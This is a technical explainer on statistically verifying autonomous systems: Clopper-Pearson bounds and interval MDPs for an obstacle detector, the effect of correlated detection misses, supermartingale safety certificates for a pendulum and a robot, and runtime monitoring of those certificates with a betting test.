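To close the first gap, Cleaveland and colleagues replace each observed rate with a Clopper-Pearson interval. For 95 detections in 100 images, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.887 to 0.984. If the true detection rate were at the lower end, the probability of 95 or more detections would be only 2.5 per cent. If it were at the upper end, the probability of 95 or fewer would be 2.5 per cent. The method uses exact binomial probabilities instead of a bell-curve approximation, so it also works for small samples and for rates close to 1, where a safety analyst most needs it. The 3/n rule is the one-sided version for samples with no misses.

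Each 95 per cent interval is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, but the proof requires every interval to be right. With 20 bins and independent data, the probability that all 20 intervals are right could be as low as 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

The remedy is to divide the permitted error among the bins. By the union bound, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is at most the sum of their individual error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep the total at or below 5 per cent, each of the 20 bins needs a 99.75 per cent interval, which has an error probability of 0.25 per cent. For 95 detections in 100 images, that interval runs from about 0.847 to 0.992. The tester observed a miss rate of 5 per cent, but the interval includes rates as high as 15.3 per cent.

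These ranges become the transition probabilities of an interval MDP, which the analyst solves backwards from the last chance to brake. At 29 metres the worst permitted miss rate is 0.153, and a miss there means a crash. For the other two bins, 80 and 60 detections in 100 images allow miss rates of up to 0.343 and 0.556. The highest crash probabilities are therefore

from 29 metres: 0.153

from 39 metres: 0.343 × 0.153 = 0.052

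from 49 metres: 0.556 × 0.052 = 0.029

The bound of 2.9 per cent is seven times the figure from the raw counts. Part of the increase is excessive, because the calculation assumes that all three batches of images gave unusually favourable results by chance. But the bound holds without assuming which of the rates are wrong or by how much.

### Variation inside a bin

For the second gap, Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic curve to the detection data and widen each interval according to how much the curve changes within the bin. In simplified form,

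widened interval = from (lower end − change) to (upper end + change)

where "change" is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the curve in that bin. The reasoning is short. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the bin's average rate. If the rate varies by no more than this change inside the bin, then the rate at any particular distance differs from the average by no more than the same amount.

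In the example, the bins are 2.5 metres wide. The curve changes by 7.4 percentage points in the bin that contains 49 metres, by 4.0 points in the next bin the car uses, and by 1.5 points in the last.

| Model of the detector | Miss at 49 m | Miss at 39 m | Miss at 29 m | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rates | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |
| Upper ends of 99.75% intervals | 55.6% | 34.3% | 15.3% | 2.9% |
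| Intervals widened by the curve | 63.0% | 38.3% | 16.7% | 4.0% |

The proof assumes that the fitted curve captures the variation within each bin. This is reasonable if the obstacle just looks smaller from further away. But a logistic curve can't both rise and fall. If a reflection hides the obstacle between 33 and 34 metres, the curve smooths over the dip in the true detection rate, and the widened interval may be too narrow at the distances where the detector fails. Collecting more images in the same bins wouldn't correct this. The analyst would have to look at the data in finer detail or choose a more flexible curve, which needs more images to fit.

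### How wide a bin should be

Narrower bins reduce the variation within each bin, but they widen the Clopper-Pearson intervals because each bin has fewer images and a smaller share of the permitted error. The table gives a hypothetical example with 2,000 images spread evenly over 50 metres, a total permitted error of 5 per cent, and a bin centred on the distance where the detector finds 80 per cent of obstacles. The last three columns are in percentage points.

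| Number of bins | Width | Images per bin | Highest miss rate from the count | Change along the curve | Highest miss rate in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 m | 400 | 25.6 | 20.0 | 45.6 |
| 10 | 5 m | 200 | 29.0 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| 20 | 2.5 m | 100 | 34.3 | 5.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 | 0.5 m | 20 | 60.7 | 1.0 | 61.7 |

The observed miss rate is 20 per cent in every row, but even the best choice of bins gives an upper bound of almost twice that. The bound hardly changes between 10 and 20 bins, but with 100 bins it is so high that a good detector looks useless. Four times as many images would roughly halve the statistical part of the widening but leave the part due to the curve's slope unchanged, so narrower bins become worthwhile as data accumulate. The best width also depends on where the curve is steep. Wide bins do little harm close to the obstacle, where the miss rate hardly changes.

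The analyst should choose the bins before looking at the results. Trying several divisions and reporting the one with the lowest crash probability would favour whichever division had the luckiest counts, and the stated 5 per cent would no longer hold.

### From a synthetic detector to YOLO11

Cleaveland and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic braking problem with a distance of 50 metres and a speed of 20 metres a second. The designers of a synthetic detector can set its true detection rates and so check whether a bound lies above the true crash probability. Simpler models without the corrections can understate the danger in the two ways seen with the simplified car.

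The second experiment used YOLO11, a neural network that finds and labels objects in camera images, in the driving simulator CARLA. This is closer to the real problem because no formula gives YOLO11's detection rate, so an analyst can only estimate it by counting how often YOLO11 succeeds. The experiment used 181,000 frames from 500 simulated runs.

As with other interval MDPs estimated from trial data, the computed bound holds only with a certain confidence, which depends on the data. CARLA's images also differ from a real camera's, so a bound for the simulated car doesn't apply to a car on a real road.

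### The same intervals in another place

A manufacturer might collect images in one city and sell the car in another. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, add a step for this case. After computing a bound for the first environment, they collect data in the new one, form a belief about its true probabilities, and calculate how much of that belief lies inside the intervals from the first environment.

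Suppose the old interval for one bin runs from 0.847 to 0.992, and the analyst at first considers every detection rate in the new city equally likely. If the detector finds the obstacle in 48 of 50 new images, the updated probability that the new rate lies inside the interval is about 98 per cent. If it finds the obstacle in only 40, that probability is about 15 per cent. The old bound on crashes then has little support in the new city, although this does not show that the car is unsafe there.

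This check is more useful than a test for whether the two cities differ. With enough data, such a test will nearly always find some difference, even one that the intervals already allow for. Wider intervals are more likely to fit the new environment, but they also raise the bound on the failure probability. Peper and colleagues tried the method on a synthetic task and on a simulated car that rocks back and forth to climb a hill while a network estimates its position from images. The check reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

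It compares probabilities, though, and two cities with the same miss rate can differ in how the misses are spread over time. The detector might miss occasional frames in one city, while in the other it might work perfectly for nine approaches and miss every frame on the tenth.

### Ten misses in a row

Real detectors process many frames a second, so a braking system can usually tolerate a few misses. Suppose ten misses in a row cause a crash and the detector misses 10 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the probability of ten in a row is 0.1¹⁰, one in ten billion. If fog causes all the misses, and the detector misses every frame of a foggy approach, the probability is 10 per cent, even though the average miss rate is the same.

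Cleaveland and colleagues' model doesn't cover the fog, because the probability of a detection in it depends only on the present state. A miss in one frame therefore doesn't make a miss in the next more likely. Peper and colleagues similarly draw the environment's influence anew at every step.

The intervals help only slightly. If the detector found the obstacle in 90 of 100 test images, the 99.75 per cent interval allows a miss rate of up to about 22.2 per cent. Assuming that rate in all ten frames, the worst case, raises the calculated probability of ten misses to about three in ten million. With lasting fog, the true probability is still more than 300,000 times as high.

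Dependence also affects the intervals, because the Clopper-Pearson calculation treats each image as an independent trial. The 181,000 CARLA frames come from 500 runs, or 362 frames per run. If they were spread evenly over 20 bins, each bin would hold 9,050 frames, about 18 from each run. For a detection rate of 95 per cent, 9,050 independent frames would give a 95 per cent interval of about half a percentage point on either side. If the 18 frames from one run always succeeded or failed together, each bin would hold only 500 independent trials, and the interval should extend about two percentage points on either side. The correct width is probably between these two, but it depends on how similar neighbouring frames are, which can't be inferred from the number of frames.

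The guarantee is sound if the detector's misses are independent given the distance. For a car in fog, it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and choosing better bins could not correct the error.

### Modelling misses that persist

One way to include fog is to add it to the state. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) did something similar for software that tracks surrounding vehicles. Each object has a hidden variable, detectable or not, that changes over time as a Markov chain. The usual model, in which misses are independent, is the special case where the variable's value at one step does not affect its value at the next.

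Suppose a miss follows another miss with probability 0.9 and follows a detection with probability 0.011. The detector still misses 10 per cent of frames on average, but the probability of ten misses in a row, starting from a given frame, is now 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9 per cent.

Even longer runs of misses matter in practice. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car that approaches a stopped one. Its tracker remembers a detected object and drops it only after nine consecutive misses, and by the paper's calculation a further five misses lead to a crash. The table compares ten misses with these fourteen:

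| How the misses are related | Ten in a row | Fourteen in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 trillion |
| A miss follows a miss with probability 0.9 | 3.9% | 2.5% |
| Fog lasts for the whole approach | 10% | 10% |

With independent misses, the tracker's memory makes the car thousands of times safer. With lasting fog it makes no difference.

An interval MDP could include the hidden feature, but it would need twice as many states. Getting the data is harder, because the tester needs recordings of whole approaches, including enough in fog, to estimate how long misses last. When the condition outlasts the manoeuvre, it is simpler to build a separate model for each condition, as Watson and colleagues did for bright and dark taxiways. An emergency stop takes a few seconds and fog lasts for hours, so an engineer could compute one crash probability for clear weather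 and another for fog.

### Evidence from traffic simulations

Recent simulations show that the pattern of misses matters as well as their number. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compared two ways of hiding vehicles from an automated car whose observations help control traffic lights. One dropped vehicles at random, and the other imitated a laser scanner, whose view a truck or bus can block for some time. The car observed a similar number of vehicles on average in both cases, but the random gaps harmed the traffic predictions less, and the lasting gaps made the software underestimate the delay.

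Short gaps in detection can be enough to cause a crash. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), a car on a simulated highway temporarily stopped detecting the vehicle ahead. Gaps of more than 0.4 seconds delayed emergency braking by 0.6 seconds on average, and the car crashed in 27.3 per cent of runs. At 20 metres a second, a car travels 12 metres in 0.6 seconds. The crashes happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new object. The simplified car above brakes fully as soon as it detects an object once, so that model leaves out this part of the delay.

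In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights, and corrupted the information reaching the controller in 9,661 of them. Missed detections, delays and detections of nonexistent objects each significantly raised the odds of a collision. The experiment measures the effects of errors the researchers chose, not how often a real detector makes them. For that, they cite earlier models that learn time-correlated errors from recorded data. Some of these use hidden Markov models, which resemble the "detectable" feature.

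### Setting aside the worst conditions

Another approach allows for conditions in which a detector misses almost everything. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, use a model that interprets images and language to recognise dangerous areas, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. Their main technical concern is correlation between missed detections, since an area that is hard to detect now will probably be hard to detect a moment later.

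Ravichandran and colleagues divide the permitted risk in two. One part covers conditions in which the robot can't detect the danger at all, and the rest covers ordinary misses, for which they assume a deliberately low detection rate. If the permitted risk were 5 per cent and the detector were blind in 2 per cent of environments, 3 per cent would remain for ordinary misses. If there were fog on 10 per cent of approaches, it would use up all the permitted risk, which is correct because the car can't see in fog. But the margin for ordinary misses isn't based on a measured correlation. They describe the guarantee as a practical one and rely on experiments to check it.

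A car could also try to notice when its detector is failing. *TRIM* monitors the internal activity of a laser-based detector over several frames, because failures often develop gradually as an object becomes hidden or a sensor degrades. Here the dependence between frames is useful, since a failure that builds up over a second gives the monitor time to react. The paper presents the monitor as a warning signal that takes little computation, not as sufficient proof of safety. A safety proof that relied on the monitor would need the probability that it and the detector fail together, and fog could well affect both.

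Testing whole runs avoids the problem of dependent frames. If a tester drives 500 independent approaches under representative conditions without a crash, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.6 per cent on the probability of a crash per approach, with 95 per cent confidence, however the misses within each approach are related. A much lower figure from the same 500 runs would depend on the model's assumptions, and for a braking system mainly on the assumption that frames are independent, which allows their miss rates to be multiplied.

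## Proving a success probability for a pendulum under random disturbance

Bacci and Parker's pendulum analysis followed sets of states forward in time and couldn't get beyond seven steps. A supermartingale certificate is a function that gives every state a number, roughly a measure of danger. The analyst checks only how this number changes on average over a single step, so there is no need to follow the system forward. If the check succeeds in every state, it gives a bound on the failure probability for runs of any length.

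In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) train the controller together with a neural network that serves as the certificate. In one of their test problems, a pendulum has to come close to upright despite random disturbances. They prove that it does so with a probability of at least 92.1 per cent from every permitted starting state.

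### Four conditions

A certificate can be explained without a neural network, using the platform robot. Suppose the robot is taking a parcel to a lift. In one step from the centre of the platform, it reaches the lift with probability 0.2, stays in the centre with probability 0.7 and drifts near the edge with probability 0.1. From near the edge, it returns to the centre with probability 0.95, stays near the edge with probability 0.04 and falls with probability 0.01, as before.

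The analyst wants to prove that the robot reaches the lift without falling first, with a probability of at least p. This is a reach-avoid property: the system must reach a target and avoid the unsafe states on the way. Write W(s) for the certificate's value in state s. It must meet four conditions:

W(s) ≥ 0, in every state

W(s) ≤ 1, in every starting state

W(s) ≥ 1/(1 − p), in every unsafe state

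expected W(next state) ≤ W(s) − ε, in every state outside the target where W(s) is below 1/(1 − p)

Here ε is a fixed positive number. For p = 0.95, the value in the unsafe states must be at least 1/0.05 = 20. Suppose the analyst tries W = 0 at the lift, 1 in the centre, 2 near the edge and 20 for a fallen robot. Only two expected values need checking:

from the centre: 0.2 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.9

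from near the edge: 0.95 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.23

The present values are 1 and 2, so W falls by at least 0.1 on average in both cases. The certificate is therefore valid with ε = 0.1, and the robot delivers its parcel with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The true probability is 99.5 per cent, so this bound is conservative. With values just under 3 near the edge and just under 193 for a fallen robot, the certificate would give a bound almost equal to the true probability.

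Without the lift, the robot would drive back and forth until it fell, so its success probability would be zero and no choice of values could prove a higher one.

### Why the risk is at most one in twenty

Suppose a gambler enters a casino with £1, can't borrow, and plays only games that are fair or favour the casino. She stops if she reaches £20. However long she plays, her expected wealth is at most £1. If q is the probability that she reaches £20, her expected wealth is also at least £20 × q, because her wealth is never negative. So q is at most 1/20, or 5 per cent.

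Mathematicians call the gambler's wealth a supermartingale, a random quantity whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its present value. For a supermartingale that never goes below zero, the same reasoning gives Ville's inequality:

probability of ever reaching the level λ ≤ starting value / λ

The certificate W takes the place of the gambler's money. It starts at 1 or less, and a run can't enter an unsafe state unless W reaches 20. At most 5 per cent of runs therefore enter an unsafe state before reaching the target, however long they last.

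A system could also avoid the unsafe states forever without reaching the target. Requiring W to fall by at least ε per step on average rules this out. W starts at no more than 1 and can't go below zero, so the expected number of steps before a run reaches either the target or the level 20 is at most 1/ε. For the platform robot, this bound is 10 steps, and the true average is about 5.5. Every run therefore ends with probability 1, and at least 95 per cent of runs end at the target.

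The guarantee ends once the system reaches the target, so it doesn't cover a robot that rolls back out of the lift. To verify only safety, an analyst can leave out the target and set ε to zero. The conditions then bound the probability of ever entering an unsafe state.

### The pendulum

The pendulum's state is its angle from upright, in radians, and its angular velocity. Žikelić and colleagues consider values between −0.7 and 0.7 for both. A run starts with both between −0.3 and 0.3 and succeeds when both are between −0.2 and 0.2. It fails if the pole leans more than 0.6 radians (34 degrees) to one side without moving back towards upright. At every step, a random disturbance shifts the angle by up to 0.01 radians, with small shifts more likely than large ones.

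The target lies inside the starting region, so about 44 per cent of the starting states count as successes before the controller acts. The 92.1 per cent is still informative because it also holds for the worst starting states, such as a pole that leans 17 degrees and is falling outwards.

The theory assumes that a run never leaves the region under study. If a fast swing could take the pendulum outside that region, the analyst would have to count leaving as a failure or extend the region.

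### Training and checking in turn

A program called the learner trains the controller and the certificate, and another called the verifier checks them. The learner starts with ordinary reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 in the target and −1 in an unsafe state. It then trains both networks on a list of states, with a penalty based on how badly W violates the conditions there. To estimate the expected next value of W, it averages over a few random disturbances. The last layer of the certificate network can output only positive numbers, so the first condition always holds.

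The verifier searches the state space for violations and returns any it finds as counterexamples, which the learner adds to its list before training again. The verifier also makes its grid of states finer after each round. The loop ends when the verifier finds no violation or reaches the time limit, which was three hours in these experiments.

Only the verifier has to be rigorous. A poor estimate by the learner can waste time, but it can't produce a false guarantee, because the verifier doesn't rely on the learner's calculations.

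To check the conditions on starting and unsafe states, the verifier divides the state space into small cells and uses interval arithmetic, as MOSAIC did, to bound W over each cell. The expected decrease is harder to check because it also depends on the controller, the physics and the disturbance. The verifier calculates it only at the grid points and has to make sure that the decrease condition also holds between them.

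### Between the grid points

A function has a Lipschitz constant of 5 if its output never changes by more than 5 times the change in its input. Let a, b and c be the Lipschitz constants of W, the physics and the controller, and suppose that no state is further than τ from a grid point. Between a state and its nearest grid point, the controller's action differs by at most c × τ, so the next state differs by at most b × (c + 1) × τ. The expected value of W at the next step then differs by at most a × b × (c + 1) × τ, and the present value of W by at most a × τ. Adding these gives a safety margin of τ × K, where

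K = a × (b × (c + 1) + 1)

If W falls by more than τ × K on average at every grid point, it also falls at every state in between.

This margin can require a very fine grid. For p = 0.95, W must rise from at most 1 at an angle of 0.3 to at least 20 at an angle of 0.6, so a is at least 19/0.3, or about 63. If b is 1 and c is 4, K is about 380. If W falls by 0.2 per step, τ must be below about 0.0005. The grid then has about 2,700 points along each side, or 7 million in total. A system with four variables and the same constants would need 50 trillion. Žikelić and colleagues also penalise large Lipschitz constants during training, because smoother networks need fewer grid points.

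The verifier can't calculate the expected value of a neural network exactly, so it divides the range of the disturbance into cells as well. For each cell, it multiplies the highest possible W by the probability of the cell, then adds up the results. Suppose that the next value of W is 2.4 + 0.4 × d, where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1 and is more likely to be near zero. With four cells of equal width, the probabilities are 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, and the bound is

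0.125 × 2.2 + 0.375 × 2.4 + 0.375 × 2.6 + 0.125 × 2.8 = 2.5

The true expected value is 2.4. Eight cells would bring the bound down to 2.45.

### What the team could prove

Besides the pendulum, the team tested a simple linear system and a vehicle that must pass between two obstacles. All three have only two state variables. As a baseline, they adapted an earlier certificate that proves only that a system eventually reaches its target. They trained it without a safety condition, then compared its values in the starting and unsafe states.

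| System | Safety considered afterwards | Safety included in training |
|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Passing between obstacles | No proof | 90.4% |

These are lower bounds, and the true success probabilities may be much higher. The pendulum's 47.9 per cent, for example, comes from the earlier certificate being about 1.9 times as high in the unsafe states as in the starting states, not from counting how often the pole fell.

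In another experiment, the team cut the initial reinforcement learning from 100 rounds to 20. With the resulting controllers fixed, the program found no certificate for any of the three systems. When it could also change the controllers, it proved a success probability of 96.7 per cent for the linear system and 80.9 per cent for the vehicle, but still found no certificate for the pendulum.

Žikelić and colleagues describe this as repairing unsafe controllers. They may be right, but a failed search doesn't show that a controller is unsafe. Further training might have made the controllers smoother, and so easier to certify, without making them much safer. Simulating them before and after that training would help tell these explanations apart.

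### Probabilities close to 1

A success probability of 92 per cent is far too low for most machines, but higher probabilities are much harder to prove this way. For p = 0.9999, W must rise from 1 in the starting states to 10,000 in the unsafe states. In the pendulum example, W's Lipschitz constant would then be at least 33,000 and K about 200,000. W is at most 1 in the starting states and can't go below zero, so it can't fall by more than 1 from there. Even if it fell by the full 1, the grid would need almost 80 billion points.

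A logarithmic certificate reduces this problem. The network outputs L(s), the natural logarithm of W(s), which has to rise only from 0 to 9.2. The condition for an expected decrease becomes

expected value of exp(L(next state) − L(s)) < 1

Errors between grid points now multiply W by a factor instead of adding to it. With the same b and c, and a certificate that falls by a fifth at each step, about 1.3 million grid points could be enough. The logarithm only changes how fine the verifier's grid has to be, and the certificate still proves the same result.

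### Continuous time

A real pendulum moves continuously, so it could enter and leave an unsafe state between two steps of the model. The steps can also distort the motion. If the pendulum's displacement halves at each step, a quarter remains after two steps, whereas 37 per cent remains after the same time if it shrinks continuously at a rate of one half per step. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, use a similar comparison to explain why a certificate for one kind of model doesn't automatically hold for the other.

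Their certificate uses the expected rate of change of W at each moment instead of the expected change over a step. For a system with one variable x, this rate is

drift × slope of W + ½ × noise² × curvature of W

The drift is the average direction of motion. Noise also affects the expected change in W, even though it pushes equally in both directions, because where W curves upwards, a push uphill raises W by more than an equal push downhill lowers it. For example, if W = x² and the controller pulls the system back with a drift of −x, the expected rate of change is −2x² + noise², which is negative only when x is far enough from zero. Near zero, W increases on average, which is one reason the conditions require a decrease only outside the target.

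Neustroev and colleagues also add a condition for staying in the target. They assume that the noise disappears when the system is exactly at rest in its goal position. This isn't realistic for a pendulum in a draught, but some such assumption is hard to avoid, because steady noise will generally push a system out of any bounded target eventually. A bound on the probability of leaving within a day or a year would usually be more useful to an engineer.

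### Building the proof into the training

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, also use continuous time but no separate verifier. They divide the state space into cells, calculate the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell, and train the networks to reduce the sum of these violations. A sum of zero proves the certificate. Their program splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that easily satisfy the conditions.

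They compared their method with that of Neustroev and colleagues, leaving out that method's condition for staying in the target. Both methods had to prove a success probability of 95 per cent for a given system. The tests used a pendulum and a standard random process whose noise grows with its distance from zero. They included this process because it can have any number of variables.

| System | Variables | Neustroev and colleagues | Kong and colleagues |
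|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 2 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Random process | 2 | 54 seconds | 14 seconds |
| Random process | 3 | Out of memory | 11 minutes |
| Random process | 4 | Not attempted | 71 minutes |
| Random process | 5 | Not attempted | 32 hours |

For the pendulum, the new method was slower even though it used only about a fifth as many cells. It has an advantage on systems with more variables, but the computing time still rises steeply as variables are added. The team also trained controllers and certificates together, including for a simplified model of the XV-15, an experimental NASA aircraft with tilting rotors. The work on this three-variable model took 23 hours. The proved success probability was again 95 per cent, while every simulated run succeeded.

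To handle more than five variables, Kong and colleagues check the conditions only at randomly chosen states. For a ten-variable version of the random process, they checked a million states and, after about a minute and a half of computing, showed with extremely high confidence that the conditions hold in all but 0.013 per cent of the state space.

The small unchecked part could still affect many runs, because in ten dimensions a small volume can be very wide. A cube with 0.013 per cent of the volume extends across 41 per cent of the range of every variable. If such a cube lay between the starting states and the target, every run might pass through it. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that the success probability is guaranteed only if the conditions also hold in the unchecked part. So the result doesn't bound the failure probability, though it is useful for finding bad certificates.

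### Value functions and unknown parameters

Reinforcement learning often produces something close to a certificate as a by-product. Many training programs estimate a value function, the expected return from each state. Suppose that the controller earns a reward of 1 for every step in the target, stays there once it arrives, and earns nothing elsewhere. With a discount γ, the value outside the target is

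value(s) = γ × expected value(next state)

Since γ is less than 1, the expected value at the next step is higher than the current value. The highest possible value is 1/(1 − γ), so W(s) = 1/(1 − γ) − value(s) is never negative and falls on average until the system reaches the target. For example, if γ is 0.99 and the target is exactly ten steps away, W is 9.6 now and 8.6 after the next step.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves results of this kind for a much wider range of tasks. Its theorems require the controller to complete the task with probability 1, so they wouldn't apply to a pendulum that fails in a few per cent of runs. The experiments used small grid worlds, where a program can calculate the values exactly. A neural network only estimates them, so a verifier would still have to check the result, but it could start from a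 much better first guess.

Certificates can also cover tasks that never end. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025) can prove, for instance, that with at least a stated probability, a system keeps returning to a certain region. Their automated method requires the physics and the controller to be polynomials, and they tested it on random walks.

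An unknown but constant parameter, such as the pendulum's mass, can be treated as part of the state. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) writes the certificate as W(s, u), where u is the parameter, and requires the conditions to hold for every permitted u. Because u stays the same throughout a run, the worst case can't combine a light pendulum at one step with a heavy one at the next, as it can in an interval MDP.

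Mallik and Žikelić let the controller's actions depend on u when they search for a suitable controller, so a result of this kind helps only if the machine can measure its own mass. If it can't measure the mass, the analyst has to fix the controller's actions in advance and prove that they work for every permitted value.

### Why certainty is out of reach

For p = 1, the required level 1/(1 − p) would be infinite, so Žikelić and colleagues allow a guarantee of 100 per cent only for tasks without unsafe states. A machine without noise stays safe forever if its safety margin never shrinks, so a certificate showing that the margin never shrinks on average might seem to guarantee the same for a machine with noise.

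This reasoning is wrong. Suppose a pole's margin grows or shrinks by 1 degree at each step with equal probability. The expected margin never changes, but a pole with 1 degree left has a 50 per cent chance of falling at the next step, and from any starting margin the pole will eventually fall with probability 1. The average does not show the bad runs, just as the expected return did not show them for the robot that took the shortcut along the edge.

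Mallik and Žikelić also warn that safety certificates of this kind are unsound when the claimed probability is 1. For that case, they recommend using a non-probabilistic certificate to prove that the system is safe under every possible disturbance. This is possible only if the disturbances are bounded, as they are in the pendulum model.

### Wrong disturbances and wrong physics

A certificate often remains valid when the probabilities are somewhat wrong, and the analyst can calculate how much error is allowed. In the platform example, suppose the chance of falling from near the edge is q instead of 0.01, and the chance of returning to the centre is lower to compensate. The expected next value of W is then 1.04 + 19 × q, which is at least 0.1 below the present value of 2 if q is no more than about 0.045. The 95 per cent guarantee therefore still holds if the robot is four times as likely to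 fall from near the edge as the analyst assumed.

The guarantee also holds if q changes from step to step, or stays high for a long time, provided it never exceeds 4.5 per cent. Ville's inequality requires only that W falls on average at each step, given everything that has happened before, so the steps need not be independent. For the car in fog, multiplying the miss rates of successive frames, as if the misses were independent, gave a far too optimistic result. A certificate avoids that mistake if it allows for the worst conditions at every step.

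Žikelić and colleagues don't make that allowance, because their verifier averages over disturbances that are independent and have a known distribution. Suppose a steady draught pushes the pendulum outwards by 0.005 radians at every step. Each push is well within the modelled limit of 0.01 radians. But where W rises by 63 per radian, the draught adds about 0.3 to the expected next value of W. This is more than the fall of 0.2 assumed earlier, so the certificate would be invalid, although the pendulum might still be safe.

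The proof also depends on knowing the physics. If the model predicts the next state with an error of up to δ, the verifier can add a × δ to its margin, where a is again the Lipschitz constant of W. With a = 63 and a fall of 0.2 per step, the proof can tolerate a prediction error of at most about 0.003, even on an infinitely fine grid.

### What sensor noise changes

These pendulum controllers receive the exact angle and velocity. With a noisy sensor, the controller acts on an observation, and the last condition becomes

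expected W(f(s, policy(g(s, sensor noise)), disturbance)) ≤ W(s) − ε

The expected value now averages over the sensor noise as well as the disturbance. If the noise is independent from step to step and has a known distribution, the proof doesn't change, because the sensor noise is another part of the disturbance. W can still depend on the true state, because only the verifier uses W, not the controller. The extra computation comes from having more kinds of noise to divide into cells.

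If the analyst knows only a limit on the sensor error, W must fall even for the most harmful reading within that limit. In a rough calculation with Lipschitz constants, an error of e changes the action by up to c × e and the expected next value of W by up to a × b × c × e. With the constants used above, a × b × c is about 250, so a fall of 0.2 per step allows an error of only about 0.05 degrees. Calculating the possible actions directly for each state would probably allow a larger error.

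The state has to include any persistent error, such as a slow drift in the angle sensor, and anything the controller stores, such as the estimate in a Kalman filter. For the racing drone Swift, 15 numbers describe the estimated state and another nine describe the errors in it. A certificate for all of them would have 24 variables, while the largest system for which Kong and colleagues proved the conditions everywhere had five.

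## Checking a certificate while the robot runs in a changed environment

The verifier checks the pendulum's certificate before the pendulum goes into use, so a steady draught can later invalidate the certificate without any outward sign. In *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor, a program that runs alongside the controller, reads the state after every step, and raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the certificate's value no longer falls as it should. They prove a limit on false alarms, but their evidence for how often the monitor detects real violations comes mostly from measurements.

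### A robot on a hill

Their main example is a robot that starts 10 units from its target and stops once it is within 1 unit. At each step it either moves forward by 0.01 or slips back by 0.01. On level ground it slips with probability 1/4, so its distance from the target falls on average by

0.75 × 0.01 − 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005

per step. The distance itself can therefore serve as the certificate. It is never negative and falls by a fixed amount on average, which proves that the robot reaches the target with probability 1. On average, the journey takes 1,800 steps.

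Suppose the real ground has a slope between positions 7 and 3 that the model left out. The slip probability rises from 1/4 at position 7 to a peak at position 5, then falls. On the mildest of the three slopes tested, the peak is 5/16, and the robot advances by 0.00375 per step there on average. On the steepest, the peak is 1/2, and the robot makes no progress there on average. Both slopes violate the condition that the distance must fall by 0.005 on average.

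The robot still reaches its target on all three slopes, but later. A violation means the proof no longer applies, so the robot may or may not reach its target. If the slope were so steep that the robot always slipped at position 5, it would never get past that point.

Every slip raises the certificate's value, but one step in four is a slip even on level ground, so a single rise does not show that the certificate's condition is violated. Systems without randomness are easier to monitor. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, check certificates for such systems by comparing the values at successive states, and a single wrong change triggers a warning. With randomness, the condition concerns the average value over all possible next states, but the monitor observes only the state that occurred.

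A monitor that counts the slips and tests whether their share is significantly above a quarter has to repeat the test after every step. If it repeated an ordinary test with a 5 per cent error rate indefinitely, it would almost certainly give a false alarm.

### The betting test

Giacobbe and colleagues use a betting game instead. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and gives each step a score:

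score = (change in the certificate + required fall) / scale

For the robot, the required fall is 0.005 and the scale is 0.02. A slip scores (0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = 3/4, and a forward step scores (−0.01 + 0.005)/0.02 = −1/4. Before each step, the monitor chooses a stake between 0 and 1. After the step,

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + stake × score)

With a constant stake of 0.5, a slip multiplies the wealth by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. On level ground, the average factor is

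0.25 × 1.375 + 0.75 × 0.875 = 1

so the bet is fair. If the slip probability is 1/2, the average factor is 1.125 and the bet favours the monitor.

The average factor exaggerates how fast wealth usually grows, because a few very lucky runs pull it up. The typical growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

0.5 × ln 1.375 + 0.5 × ln 0.875 = 0.0925

The monitor raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ, where δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For δ = 5 per cent, the threshold is 20. Since ln 20 is about 3.0 and the logarithm of wealth typically grows by 0.0925 per step, wealth typically reaches the threshold after 3.0/0.0925, or about 32 steps. On level ground, the logarithm typically falls by 0.021 per step, so wealth shrinks by about 2 per cent per step.

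### Why false alarms stay rare

The monitor's chance of raising a false alarm is the same as a gambler's chance of turning £1 into £20, which is at most 5 per cent by Ville's inequality. The inequality applies because two conditions hold. While the certificate is valid, the expected score is never above zero, so no bet raises the expected wealth. Wealth also can't become negative, because no score is below −1 and no stake is above 1.

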